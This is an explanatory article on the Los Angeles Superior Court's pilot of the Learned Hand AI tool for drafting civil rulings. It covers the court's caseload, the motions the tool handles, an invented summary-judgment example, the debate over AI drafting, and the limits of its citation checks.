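# The Los Angeles Superior Court's pilot of the Learned Hand AI tool in civil cases

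## The court's civil workload and the start of the pilot

Learned Hand is an artificial intelligence tool that summarises court filings, researches the law and drafts rulings for judges. In February 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, gave six of its civil judges access to the tool in a pilot that runs until early 2027. Their research attorneys, court-employed lawyers who read filings and draft memos or rulings for judges, also have access. The company that makes the tool is also called Learned Hand, after an American federal judge. Shlomo Klapper, a lawyer who once clerked for a federal appeals court, founded the company in 2024.

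Every county in California has one superior court, which hears nearly every kind of case, from traffic tickets to murder. When it announced the pilot, Learned Hand said the Los Angeles court has nearly 600 judicial officers (judges, and the commissioners and referees who do much of the same work) in 36 courthouses, serves over 10 million residents, and receives about 1.2 million new cases a year.

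The Los Angeles figures in the Judicial Council of California's *Trial Court Operational Metrics 2026 Report* (2026) add up to 1.26 million filings in the year to June 2025. Of those, 672,000 were infractions, mostly traffic tickets. Plaintiffs filed about 111,000 "unlimited" civil cases that year, which are those with more than $35,000 at stake, and about 133,000 "limited" ones over smaller sums. Judges spend little more than a minute on an average infraction and 119 minutes on an average unlimited civil case, according to a draft statewide study in the *Data Analytics Advisory Committee Materials for August 20, 2026* (2026) from the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts.

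### How a motion becomes an order

Few civil cases reach trial. Much of a civil judge's work is ruling on motions, which are written requests for a decision before, during or after trial. For example, a defendant may ask the judge to throw out a claim, or a plaintiff may ask the judge to force the other side to hand over documents. In a motion for summary judgment, a party asks the judge to end a case or a claim without trial because no material fact is in real dispute.

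The party making the motion books a hearing date on the judge's calendar, then files a legal argument and supporting evidence. California's Code of Civil Procedure sets filing deadlines by counting back from the hearing. For an ordinary motion, the moving party files at least 16 court days before the hearing, the opponent responds nine court days before, and the moving party replies five court days before. Summary judgment requires at least 81 days' notice because the evidence can run to thousands of pages. In both cases, whoever prepares the matter for the judge has the complete file for only the last week or two before the hearing.

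In many courtrooms, a research attorney reads both sides' papers, looks up the cases they cite, searches for authority they missed, and writes a memo or a proposed ruling. Recent law graduates working as law clerks do similar work. The judge reads the memo or proposed ruling along with the papers, revises it as needed, and may then issue a tentative ruling, a provisional decision on the motion. Under the state's rules of court, the judge either posts the tentative ruling by 3 p.m. on the court day before the hearing or announces it on the day of the hearing.

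A tentative ruling is not binding, but it lets the lawyers see which points trouble the judge and spend the hearing on those. Sometimes the losing side reads it and decides not to argue. After the hearing, the judge adopts the tentative ruling, revises it, or takes the matter under submission to consider it further. The final decision becomes an order. Under the state constitution, a judge who leaves a submitted matter undecided for more than 90 days cannot draw a salary until it is resolved.

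Learned Hand enters in the middle of this sequence, at the reading, research and drafting that a research attorney would otherwise do alone.

### The evidence of delay and short staffing

The Judicial Council's main gauge of whether a court is keeping up is its clearance rate, the number of cases closed in a year for every 100 filed. The Judicial Council of California gives these figures for civil cases in Los Angeles, by fiscal year:

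| Type of case | Filed, 2023–24 | Filed, 2024–25 | Change | Closed per 100 filed, 2023–24 | Closed per 100 filed, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited civil | 99,791 | 110,774 | +11% | 92 | 83 |
| Limited civil | 101,559 | 132,511 | +30% | 81 | 82 |
| Unlawful detainer (eviction) | 46,825 | 41,059 | −12% | 111 | 115 |
| Small claims | 25,720 | 25,271 | −2% | 101 | 103 |

The court's clearance rate worsened in unlimited civil cases. The court closed about 1,000 more of them than the year before, but plaintiffs filed about 11,000 more. The council estimates the resulting backlog at 9,007 cases, a figure that reflects only how far the clearance rate fell from one year to the next. In total, the court took in about 18,300 more unlimited cases than it closed. The council reports no backlog in limited civil cases because the clearance rate held steady, although the court took in about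 24,000 more than it closed.

In Los Angeles, 64% of unlimited civil cases ended within 12 months, 78% within 18 months and 87% within two years, short of California's official goals of 75%, 85% and 100%. The court is much larger than the average California court, but its results are close to the statewide figures of 65%, 78% and 86%. San Francisco's court finished only 48% of such cases within a year.

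None of the council's nine yearly metrics measures the wait for a hearing date on a motion, which is the delay that a tool for preparing motions could most directly affect. The time from filing to final disposition is a poor substitute because a case can also sit for months while the parties exchange documents, negotiate or wait for a trial date.

Dividing the year's filings by 600 judicial officers gives about 185 unlimited and 220 limited civil cases each, but many of those officers hear only criminal, family or juvenile matters, so a civil judge's docket is much larger. In the draft workload study, the Judicial Council of California's analysts estimate that a judge has 212 working days a year and 431 minutes a day for cases. At the median of 119 minutes per unlimited civil case, that is enough time for about 770 such cases a year. At that rate, the unlimited civil cases filed in Los Angeles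 in 2024–25 would occupy about 144 judges full time, and the 11% increase from the previous year would alone occupy 14. These estimates are rough because the median is taken across courts and some complex cases in the unlimited category take far longer.

The same draft, which the analysts prepared for the council's October 2026 meeting, finds that California needs 159 more judgeships in 18 courts, up from 98 in the previous assessment in 2022. The list of courts is in a companion report, so the number is evidence of a statewide shortage but not of one in Los Angeles.

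Judicial vacancies are better documented. The Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Vacancy Report* (2026) listed 14 vacant Los Angeles judgeships on 1 February, as the pilot began. The Council counted 27 on 1 June and 23 on 1 August. Retirements explain much of the spring rise. According to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court sees wave of retirements as longtime judges depart* (2026), six judges and a commissioner were due to retire in May, which would bring the year's departures to 20. At its highest, the shortfall was under 5% of the bench. The vacancies strain the colleagues who cover the empty courtrooms, but new appointments can fill them.

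Research attorney vacancies at the court fell between mid-2024 and mid-2025, which weakens the argument that a staffing crisis justifies the pilot. In July 2024, 30 of the 181 budgeted positions in the court's main attorney grade were vacant (17%). A year later, 10 of 180 were vacant, but law clerk vacancies had risen from three to six among about 35 positions. Including senior attorneys, the court had about 220 lawyers and clerks in these grades in mid-2025, or a little more than one for every three judicial officers. Some of them may do other legal work for the court, so the number available for research could be smaller.

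A vacancy rate compares staff with budgeted positions, and the budget may be too small. Under the council's workload formula, the court needed $791 million for staff and operations in 2024–25. It received $725 million, or 91.7% of that, slightly below the state average of 92.8%. In a survey of 310 judicial officers in 17 other superior courts, respondents said shortages of staff, including research attorneys, make each case take longer.

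But the court's largest staff shortages are in other jobs, which a drafting tool can't fill. In July 2025 the court lacked 23% of its budgeted court reporters, 18% of its legal process clerks and 35% of the interpreters in its biggest interpreter grade. The best evidence of the need the pilot addresses is that unlimited civil filings have risen while the share of them that the court closes has fallen.

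### What the court bought

The company and the court did not announce the pilot publicly until 18 March 2026. The next day, the Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026) confirmed that the partnership had begun in February. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that obtained documents on the deal, reported in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) that some of the court's judges learned of the contract only in March, at a presentation by two colleagues.

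CalMatters reports that the contract is worth roughly $314,000. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times article, which reported a cost of just over $300,000, about six participating judges and an end date in early 2027. That is about $52,000 per judge, although the contract also provides for tests in other divisions of the court, including the criminal division. The Riverside County superior court signed a $10,000 agreement with the company in the same month and gave the tool to seven attorneys. The Los Angeles contract amounts to less than 0.05% of the court's yearly allocation under the workload formula.

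In the announcement, Presiding Judge Sergio C. Tapia II tied the pilot to the volume of cases and to filings that often run to thousands of pages. He said the court wanted to find out how such technology might help judicial officers work "more efficiently and effectively." David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said the court would use AI only for administrative and research support, and that generative AI (software that produces text or other content on request) would not make judicial decisions. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, described the purpose more tentatively to CalMatters, as a chance to explore whether AI has a place in the judicial branch.

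These aims are modest, and the court and the company set no target in their announcement for hours saved, motions decided or months of delay removed. Klapper makes the more ambitious argument that courts need AI to reduce their backlogs.

### Klapper's flood

Klapper argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT have made it easy to write a complaint or a motion, so more people will sue without a lawyer. Courts that already struggle will then, in his view, face an exponential rise in work. KFI AM 640 quotes him as saying, "The system is drowning and the flood hasn't even started." He says hiring cannot keep pace, so every judge and staff attorney will need an AI clerk.

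He has a product to sell, which is a reason to check the argument and no reason to dismiss it.

The most widely repeated statistic in this debate is a 49% rise in lawsuits, which comes from Fisher Phillips' *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* (2026), an article by a law firm that defends employers. The firm counted only employment lawsuits that people filed without a lawyer, and found that they rose nationwide from 4,100 to 6,400 in 2025. It gave no separate figure for Los Angeles. A rise from 4,100 to 6,400 is 56%, and would be at least 53% even if both totals were rounded to the nearest hundred, so either the percentage or one of the totals is wrong.

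Still, employment suits without a lawyer have increased. In a notice that May, Fisher Phillips reported that employment suits brought by attorneys grew only 15%, so a general rise in such disputes would not explain the whole increase. FordHarrison's *Hey Claude, Write Me a Lawsuit* cites a second count, from the legal analytics company Lex Machina, in which employment cases without a lawyer rose from 2,052 in 2021 to 4,388 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 2,000 lower than Fisher Phillips's, so the two must be counting different sets of cases, but both show an increase. LexisNexis (2026), drawing on Lex Machina's data, reports that the share of federal employment suits without a lawyer rose from under 10% in 2021 to over 16% in 2025. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports a similar pattern in housing, with a 69% jump in federal Fair Housing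 Act suits by people without lawyers.

I would not put all of this down to chatbots. LexisNexis describes steady growth from 2021, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022.

 

The evidence for Los Angeles itself is thinner. According to 860 AM The Answer's *Lawsuits surged in already busy L.A. courts in 2025*, Lex Machina found that the superior courts of Los Angeles and Orange counties took in more civil lawsuits in 2025 than in any year since 2016. But consumer debt collectors, which have lawyers and file in bulk, were among the main sources of that growth. Small claims court is a better test of Klapper's idea that easier drafting draws new litigants into court, because California generally bars lawyers from appearing there and ordinary people prepare their own cases. Small claims filings fell by 2% in Los Angeles in 2024–25 and barely moved statewide. This does not refute him, because the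 forms are short and were never hard to fill in, and the figures stop in June 2025. But it does suggest that a surge in new litigants had not reached every part of the court by then.

Newer evidence comes from two other California counties. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reported in November 2026 that Stanford University researchers had found signs of AI writing in more than a third of that year's civil complaints in Santa Clara and San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases. The researchers had to calibrate their detectors for this purpose, because software trained on general prose can misclassify legal boilerplate. Their result makes it hard to doubt the first step of Klapper's argument, that people use AI to write lawsuits on a large scale. It leaves the second step open, because someone who drafts a complaint with a chatbot might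 have sued anyway.

The burden could also grow without any increase in the number of cases. One Fisher Phillips lawyer received a seven-page motion within about 30 minutes of filing an answer to a lawsuit, and another received a memorandum of more than 40 pages with hundreds of pages of evidence, both from people without lawyers. These are anecdotes from lawyers on one side, but judges surveyed for the draft workload study also listed AI-generated filings by self-represented litigants among the reasons that cases take longer. Longer and more numerous motions add directly to research attorneys' work, so for a pilot built around motions, this may matter more than growth in the number of cases. So far the effect is barely visible in the averages for ordinary civil cases. The time judges spend on an unlimited civil case has changed by less than 20% since the 2019 study, though the new measurements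 date from 2024 in Los Angeles and 2025 elsewhere.

Klapper told CalMatters that hiring would neither match the coming increase nor solve the present crisis. The court's record with attorneys is more encouraging, since it added 19 to its main grade in a single year, but the Legislature has to authorise and fund any new judgeships. If unlimited civil filings kept growing as they did in 2024–25, Los Angeles would need the equivalent of about 14 more full-time judges each year, whether chatbots or debt collectors caused the growth.

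## The tasks and motions given to the tool

David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters in May 2026 that the six judges and their research attorneys mainly use Learned Hand to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. Learned Hand said in its March announcement that a judge uploads the case materials and gets back a package matched to the type of motion, with an organised record, research, analysis, a draft and a check of the citations.

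All of these tasks are preparation, which the court is targeting because of delays in hearing motions. Judge Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's Civil Division, told the lawyers Kabateck and Karnikian (2026) in their podcast episode *Not if, but when* that the limited capacity of research attorneys drives the delay between filing a motion and getting it heard.

The tasks differ in how close they come to deciding the case. Drafting a ruling comes closer than indexing exhibits because the draft includes a proposed outcome.

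### The motions

The court says it will use the tool mainly on civil motions, including those for summary judgment and approval of class-action settlements, according to KFI AM 640. Legaltech Hub's product directory entry, *Learned Hand AI*, also lists demurrers and motions to compel among the types the software supports. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, found two more on the company's website: motions in limine, which ask the judge before trial to keep certain evidence from the jury, and requests for relief after a criminal conviction.

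A party that wants summary judgment in California must file a "separate statement", a numbered list of the facts it considers undisputed, with the evidence for each. The opponent responds to each fact and cites its own evidence. The judge then decides whether any fact that matters is in real dispute.

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many, and a settlement binds members who never took part. The judge therefore has to find the settlement fair, adequate and reasonable, once before members receive notice and again after they have had a chance to object.

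A demurrer is a defendant's argument that the complaint fails even if every fact in it is true. In a motion to compel, one side asks the judge to make the other answer questions or hand over documents. The motion often lists dozens of requests, each with the reply and the reasons the reply is inadequate.

Such motions suit software because they are long and have a fixed legal test. A program can search 3,000 pages for every mention of a date far faster than a person can read them, and the test sets out what to look for and in what order. Legaltech Hub says the tool's analysis follows the procedural standard for the particular motion and jurisdiction rather than a generic format.

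Not every motion on the list has both a fixed test and a long record. A demurrer has a fixed test but a short record, since the judge reads little beyond the complaint. A class settlement has a long record and a familiar list of factors, such as the strength of the claims and the risk of losing at trial, but the law does not fix their weights, so two judges could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to approve the settlement. Summary judgment fits both criteria best, and it can also end a case.

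That makes it a bold place to start. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), a guide by a Louisiana appellate judge, suggests that trial judges adapt his method particularly for routine motions with limited filings, and expand from there. Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote, so caution about long filings may be outdated, but the advice to begin where a mistake would do little harm still applies.

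### One invented motion, task by task

The following case is invented. A shopper slips on spilled cooking oil in a supermarket aisle at 4:10 p.m. and sues the store. California law does not make a store pay for every spill. The shopper has to show that the store knew about the oil, or that it lay there long enough for a reasonably careful store to find it. The store moves for summary judgment on the ground that an employee checked the aisle 20 minutes before the fall. The two sides' papers run to 900 pages, and these three facts matter most:

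| Fact the store calls undisputed | Store's evidence | Shopper's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shopper fell at 4:10 p.m. | Security video | Undisputed |
| 2. An employee inspected the aisle at 3:50 p.m. and found it clean | Inspection log with the employee's signature | Disputed: he testified that he sometimes filled in the log at the end of his shift |
| 3. No employee knew about the oil before the fall | Manager's sworn statement | Undisputed |

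The previous entry in the log is from 2:50 p.m., so if the 3:50 inspection didn't happen, the aisle went unchecked for 80 minutes. The shopper's lawyer attached the employee's time card only to show that he worked that day, but the card also records a break from 3:40 to 4:00 p.m., which neither side mentions.

**Organising the record** means sorting the papers, pulling out facts and dates, and linking each to its page. This is the task furthest from a decision, but it still involves choosing what belongs together. If the software files the time card under "employment records", a judge reading about the inspection may never see it. Putting the break on a timeline would make the conflict with the log obvious. A judge has discretion over whether to consider evidence that the separate statements leave out, but must know the evidence exists to use that discretion.

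**Summarising** the filings requires selecting facts. One accurate summary would be that the store inspected the aisle 20 minutes before the fall and the shopper questions the log. Another would be that the employee who signed the log admits to sometimes filling it in later. A judge who read only the first would start out leaning towards the store, and one who read only the second would lean towards the shopper.

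**Legal research** finds the statutes and past decisions that govern the motion. The leading decision here is a real one, *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), in which the California Supreme Court held that a jury may infer from the lack of a recent inspection that a hazard had been there long enough for the store to find it. Research involves choosing which decisions to put first and how broadly to read them. Kralik points out that briefs, treatises and even appellate opinions often overstate what an earlier case decided, and that careful readers disagree about which parts of an opinion are binding.

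The tool also checks the lawyers' research. *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists "flagging when lawyers bend the truth" among its functions. Suppose the store's brief cites *Ortega* for a rule that an inspection every 30 minutes is always enough. The court set no such interval, and a warning would keep the judge from relying on the brief. Other cases are harder because the ways lawyers stretch precedents range from fair argument to misrepresentation, and the tool needs some threshold for flagging them.

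**Analysing the issues** means applying the law to the evidence. On summary judgment, the store must first show that the shopper cannot prove an essential part of the case. The shopper has to produce evidence of a real dispute only if the store does this. In Kowal and Lewis's podcast episode *How appellate attorneys beat summary judgments, with Yisrael Gelb*, Gelb, an appellate lawyer, advises people opposing these motions to attack the first showing before they turn to their own burden, because that showing is often inadequate. Software that only compared the two sides' columns of facts would skip the first step, where the store might lose.

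If the log gets the store past that step, the judge cannot decide whether the employee is telling the truth. The question is whether a reasonable jury could find that nobody inspected the aisle at 3:50, and whoever answers it has nearly decided the motion. The employee's testimony that he "sometimes" filled in the log late may be too vague to support that finding about this particular day, but with the time card, the finding looks quite reasonable.

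**Drafting a tentative ruling** means writing the result and the reasons as a judicial decision. If the analysis favored the shopper, the draft would deny the motion and identify the 3:50 inspection as a disputed fact. It would also cite the log, the testimony and the time card, since California law requires a judge who denies summary judgment on this ground to refer to the evidence that shows the dispute. Unless the judge has told the software how to decide the motion, the outcome in the draft comes from the software.

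A draft also reflects every earlier choice. If the software left out the time card when it organised the record, the summary and the analysis would lack it too, and the draft might grant the motion and end the shopper's case, even if every citation were correct. KFI AM 640 reports that the software uses samples of a judge's own writing to help structure arguments and draft rulings, so the draft might also read much as if the judge had written it.

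### Whether drafting counts as assistance

In the March announcement, Slayton limited AI to "administrative or research support". Organising, summarising and legal research fit that description. Analysis may not, and drafting a tentative ruling does not unless "research support" covers everything a research attorney does. The same announcement lists analysis and drafting assistance among the things the software will provide.

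Riff has been more guarded than Slayton. In April, Riff (2026), in *No 'Horror' here*, described a tool that "might, someday" help judges and research attorneys produce first drafts of orders and opinions. The Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026) reports that in June he called fears that judges were using generative AI to draft orders misplaced and said, "It is not true." Weeks earlier, Slayton had named help with tentative rulings as one of the main current uses. They could both be right if, as a court spokesperson told CalMatters, the testing uses motions that judges have already decided. The tool would then be drafting rulings, but the drafts would never become orders.

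The court says the tool will not reach conclusions. *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, in the Los Angeles Times, described it as using samples of a judge's writing "to help reach conclusions". The newspaper's phrase caused some of the alarm about the tool. Justice Arthur Gilbert, who once sat on the same trial court, quoted it as a reason for dismay in the Daily Journal's *The horror! The horror!*

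The court's main defence of the tool is that research attorneys and law clerks have long given judges the same kind of help with summaries, research, analysis and drafting. "This assistance does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role in decision-making," Rob Oftring Jr., the court's chief spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times.

This accurately describes how courts work. Judges routinely start from a ruling that someone else drafted, and the judge who adopts it is still responsible for it. If a research attorney can write a draft without becoming the judge, software doesn't become the judge just by writing one. But Oftring is defending drafting as legitimate help, which is different from Slayton's claim that the help stops at administration and research.

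Kralik accepts that research attorneys write drafts but denies that the software is comparable. A judge supervises a research attorney directly, can train that person in the judge's own approach, and can ignore or reassign one whose work is poor. He threw out some research attorneys' memos because he did not need "a third bad brief" on top of the parties' two. His last research attorney earned his trust by learning how he thought about cases. Part of this objection is weak, since a judge can discard a software draft at least as easily as an attorney's memo. His point about training is better. A program can learn how a judge sounds from samples of the judge's writing, but that is not the same as working with a judge who explains what was wrong with the last memo.

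Kralik also objects that the program could spread a mistake more widely than a research attorney would. When one attorney misreads a case, the mistake reaches the few judges who use that attorney's work. If the program misreads it, every courtroom with the program could repeat the mistake. Klapper presents uniformity as a benefit and hopes that people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. Kralik replies that unsettled law develops better when trial judges approach the question differently. Because the pilot has six judges, this argument concerns what would happen if the court expanded it.

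The comparison with research attorneys also assumes that a judge has one. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026), a California trial judge, reports a caseload of about 890 unlimited and 40 limited civil cases, with a third of one research attorney's time to help with them. Without the software, a judge in that position may have no draft to work from.

Schwartz nevertheless describes drafting more directly than the Los Angeles court does. She describes uses ranging from writing summaries and organising data to proposing analyses, rulings and orders, which she considers far more consequential. She uses the term "adjudicative AI" for tools that take a more direct part in deciding cases, excluding the AI research tools that lawyers already use. By that definition, Los Angeles is testing adjudicative AI. She wants courts to discuss it openly, with public information about what the products can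 do, but does not say that they must avoid it.

Others would limit the software to earlier steps in the sequence. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told CalMatters that AI suits routine, repetitive tasks and that he hesitates to trust it with analysis and conclusions. *Does the future of judging look like Billings Learned Hand* (Kelley, 2026), a letter from a judge in Paso Robles, treats written judicial reasoning as inherently human work. On that view, writing out the reasons is part of how a judge decides, so drafting cannot be a clerical step after the decision. In the invented case, a judge who tried to write a ruling for the store would have to explain why the testimony about the log did not matter, and might decide to rule against the store as a result.

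A line based on the type of task misses something, though, because the same task can come before or after the judge makes up their mind. A paper by Smith, Howard and Edezhath, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026), looks for the particular points in a court's workflow that can admit AI without offending due process. Schlegel, in *The Order of Work*, gives a concrete sequence, with a summary judgment motion as his example:

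1. Software checks the filing against the court's rules and links each citation to its source.
2. A law clerk reads the briefs and certifies that a first analysis is complete. The other tools stay locked until then.
3. AI builds a timeline, sets out the competing arguments and writes a neutral memo with no conclusions.
4. The judge, who has also reviewed the record, sets a direction and explains the reasons.
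5. Only then does AI help with the draft, to express what the judge has already decided.

In the supermarket case, the judge would first conclude that a jury could doubt the 3:50 inspection, and the software would then write up the denial. The decision would be the judge's, even if the software might have produced the same draft without it. This boundary is clearer than "administrative or research support", and a court could enforce it by locking the drafting function until the judge has decided. The safeguard Los Angeles has described applies after drafting, when judges must review and edit a draft before they adopt it. The software can therefore still propose the outcome first, and the safeguard depends on how well the judge reviews the draft.

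### Riverside County's narrower trial

The Riverside County superior court has given the same tool a smaller role. Seven attorneys who work on civil and probate cases have access, and CalMatters reports that they mainly use it to draft research memos that help judges reach decisions. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, said they are not using it to draft tentative rulings. He described the trial as "kicking the tires", mainly to find out whether the tool helps staff do their jobs.

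Riverside's arrangement puts a lawyer between the software and the judge, whereas judges in Los Angeles can also use the tool directly. The attorney working on a Riverside memo can find the missing time card before the judge reads anything. This separation is limited, though, because research memos often analyse the issues and may recommend a result. A memo that advises the judge to grant the motion contains the same choice as a draft ruling that grants it. How far Riverside has kept the tool from the decision therefore depends on whether its memos make recommendations.

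In emails that CalMatters obtained, Klapper proposed starting the tool on one common civil motion and then expanding "quickly once we earn our stripes." He suggested that Sarah Hodgson, a Riverside court executive, list the motions and workflows "that generate the most pain." About two weeks later, she sent back the ones "that want to drive us into retirement," including discovery and attorney fee motions.

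Discovery motions and attorney fee motions are both sensible candidates. Discovery motions include the motions to compel that the software already supports. In an attorney fee motion, the winning side asks the loser to pay its lawyers, and someone at the court may have to go through the bills line by line to decide whether the hours and rates were reasonable. The work is tedious and the record is long. A mistake usually costs money, which an appeal can restore.

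The court steered Klapper towards the criminal matters with the most paperwork, such as parole revocation and habeas petitions in death penalty cases, in which prisoners challenge the legality of their conviction or sentence. The software could generally save more reading when the record is longer. Death penalty cases offer the largest potential saving, but they are also where a wrong draft could do the most harm.

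## How the software writes and checks a draft

Nearly everything known about how Learned Hand turns a case file into a draft comes from the company, either directly or through journalists and a product directory. The design should protect well against invented cases, the best-known failing of AI in law, but it offers less protection against subtler errors, such as a ruling that leaves out important evidence.

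### From the case file to a draft

According to Legaltech Hub, a judge or research attorney uploads the papers, or the court syncs them to the software from its case management system. The software then works through the tasks from organising the record to drafting a memo or order, which the user can edit in the program or export to Word.

Learned Hand says it has built a dedicated workflow for each major type of motion, so a judge should be able to get a draft without writing a prompt (the instructions that a chatbot user types in). The software also takes follow-up questions. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites research in which models' judgments about the ordinary meaning of legal text depended heavily on the exact phrasing of the question. Using the same wording to request every summary judgment draft would remove one arbitrary difference between courtrooms.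 But the company chooses that wording, and a judge who never sees it can't tell what it emphasises.

The software runs on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. CalMatters reports that it combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A system like this can use different models for different steps, such as one to pull dates from exhibits and another to write the draft. It can also have one company's model check another's work, which helps if the two usually make different mistakes. Learned Hand does not appear to have published how it divides the work or which versions of the models it uses.

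The samples of a judge's writing used to shape a draft's style could also affect its content, because old rulings contain standard paragraphs on the law that may be out of date. For example, a 2024 ruling might recite the 75 days' notice that California then required for summary judgment motions. The state now requires 81 days.

The company says it limits the software's legal research to a defined set of sources. Learned Hand's (2025) press release about an earlier customer, the Michigan Supreme Court, quotes Klapper calling the platform "a closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities and guidance from the court. Systems of this kind usually rely on retrieval, in which the software searches a library of statutes and decisions and gives the model the passages it finds, with instructions to write from them.

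Without a library of sources, a model has to cite from memory, and most models do this badly. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying or completing case citations from memory, and the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. Newer models are not consistently better. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. The share of citations that were invented or carried the wrong case name fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

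So there is good reason to restrict the sources, but doing so doesn't guarantee that the search finds the right decision or that the model describes it correctly. The model also retains what it learned in training, so a draft could still include outside material even when the model is told to use only the library.

Uploading files also raises the question of who else can see them. Most civil filings are public, but sealed exhibits, judges' questions and unfinished drafts are not. Neither the March announcement nor CalMatters's account of the contract covers how long the company or its model suppliers keep this material, or whether they may train on it. Ho and Martin argue that courts need enforceable terms, such as a guarantee that suppliers retain no data. They warn that an AI company with a case before a judge should not be able to read that judge's prompts and adjust its strategy. They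 were writing about judges' personal accounts, but the concern also applies to Learned Hand, which runs on three AI companies' models.

### The machine check

The company's website describes a fact-checking process called Deep Verify, which compares every sentence of a generated order with the sources it cites, KFI AM 640 reports. Legaltech Hub gives a fuller account of what is apparently the same feature. For each citation, the software asks:

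1. Does the cited case exist?
2. Is the page reference accurate?
3. Does the decision support the statement?

The software flags citations that look fabricated, mischaracterised or unsupported, and it runs the same check on the parties' briefs. The March announcement also promised "multiple verification passes", but the company did not explain how the passes differ.

Suppose a draft says that a store must use reasonable care to keep its premises safe, and cites page 1205 of *Ortega v. Kmart*. The case begins at page 1200 of volume 26 of the California Supreme Court's reports. To check that the case exists, the software looks up that volume and page and compares the case name. To check the cited page, it opens page 1205 and looks for a passage on the store's duty. It then has to determine whether the passage means what the draft says it means.

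Ordinary software can reliably look up a passage, but deciding what the passage means takes reading comprehension, so in practice a language model has to do it. The most important part of the machine check therefore has the same weaknesses as the software that wrote the draft.

Links let a person repeat the check. The company says that every output links automatically to its source in the case file, and that a user can select a statement to see where it came from. "We don't just tell the judges to trust us," Klapper said, according to KFI AM 640. The links are useful even if the machine check fails, but only when somebody opens them and reads the source. The law firm Steptoe notes of legal AI generally that a link shows that a source exists, but not that the source supports the sentence, is still good law or fits the record.

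Reading the sources for 40 citations at two minutes each would take 80 minutes, about two-thirds of the median time a California judge spends on an entire unlimited civil case. Research attorneys, who could do the reading instead, are also short of time.

### Errors the check can catch and miss

The table below lists errors that could appear in a draft ruling. The last column gives the likely result if the check works as the company describes.

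| Error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The draft cites a decision that no court ever issued | Caught by a lookup |
| Real case misdescribed | The draft cites a genuine decision for a rule it does not contain | Caught if the model reads the passage correctly |
| Contrary evidence left out | In the supermarket case, the draft cites the inspection log accurately and never mentions the time card | Passes, because every sentence matches its source |
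| Wrong legal test | The draft applies the federal test for summary judgment in a California court, with accurate quotations | Passes, because every citation is genuine |

**Misdescribed cases** can be hard to spot because the citation looks right. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from a court filing that correctly cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a well-known decision on preserving evidence, but quoted words that do not appear in the opinion. Legal research products make this kind of mistake too. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views, one lawyer said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite cases that do not stand for the stated principle. The lawyer gave the example of an answer about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, which cited a case that did not support it.

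A sentence-by-sentence check cannot catch **omissions** because it examines only what is in the draft. An experiment by Ho and Martin shows how omissions arise. They asked Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, to analyse the public comments on a federal agency's decision to rescind its environmental regulations. The model searched a docket of 88,800 comments and produced a structured memo with verifiable citations in 18 minutes. Ho and Martin discovered only by inspecting its working that it had retrieved just the top 10 results for each search. A judge who checked every citation would have found nothing wrong but might still have missed an important objection.

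A model that relies on the briefs can also miss important issues. When Ho and Martin had a model write questions for a judge to ask at oral argument, it covered each issue about as much as the briefs had, though judges often use argument to ask about what the parties avoided. In the supermarket case, neither side mentioned the employee's break, so a tool that followed the briefs would probably miss it too.

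A check for omissions would have to run the other way, from the record to the draft. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies this approach to sworn testimony, with the aim of showing a human reviewer what a summary left out as well as what it got wrong. For summary judgment, software could check that the draft addresses every disputed fact in the separate statements. That would be useful, but it would miss the time card, which is in the exhibits but not in either side's separate statement.

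**A wrong legal test** can do even more damage because it affects the whole ruling. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Celotex v. Catrett* (1986), a defendant seeking summary judgment in federal court can shift the burden to the plaintiff by pointing out that the plaintiff has no evidence on an essential point. In California, under *Aguilar v. Atlantic Richfield* (2001), the defendant must present evidence that the plaintiff lacks the necessary proof and cannot reasonably obtain it. A draft that ruled for the defendant based on the *Celotex* test would therefore be wrong in Los Angeles, even if it quoted the case accurately.

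*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter standard that would cover such errors. Under it, a claim is reliable only if the authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the case, and an evaluation should also count authority that the software left out. Learned Hand's motion-specific analysis may address part of this. If the company has written the California test into its summary judgment workflow, the *Celotex* mistake is unlikely, but the citation check would not reveal a mistake in the workflow itself.

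The parties' briefs also need checking, because a brief that misstates an earlier case could mislead a drafting tool. When Ho and Martin included a made-up account of an earlier decision in a question to a model, the model accepted it and based its answer on it. Filings with false accounts of cases are common enough to be a concern. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

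### Independent tests of legal AI

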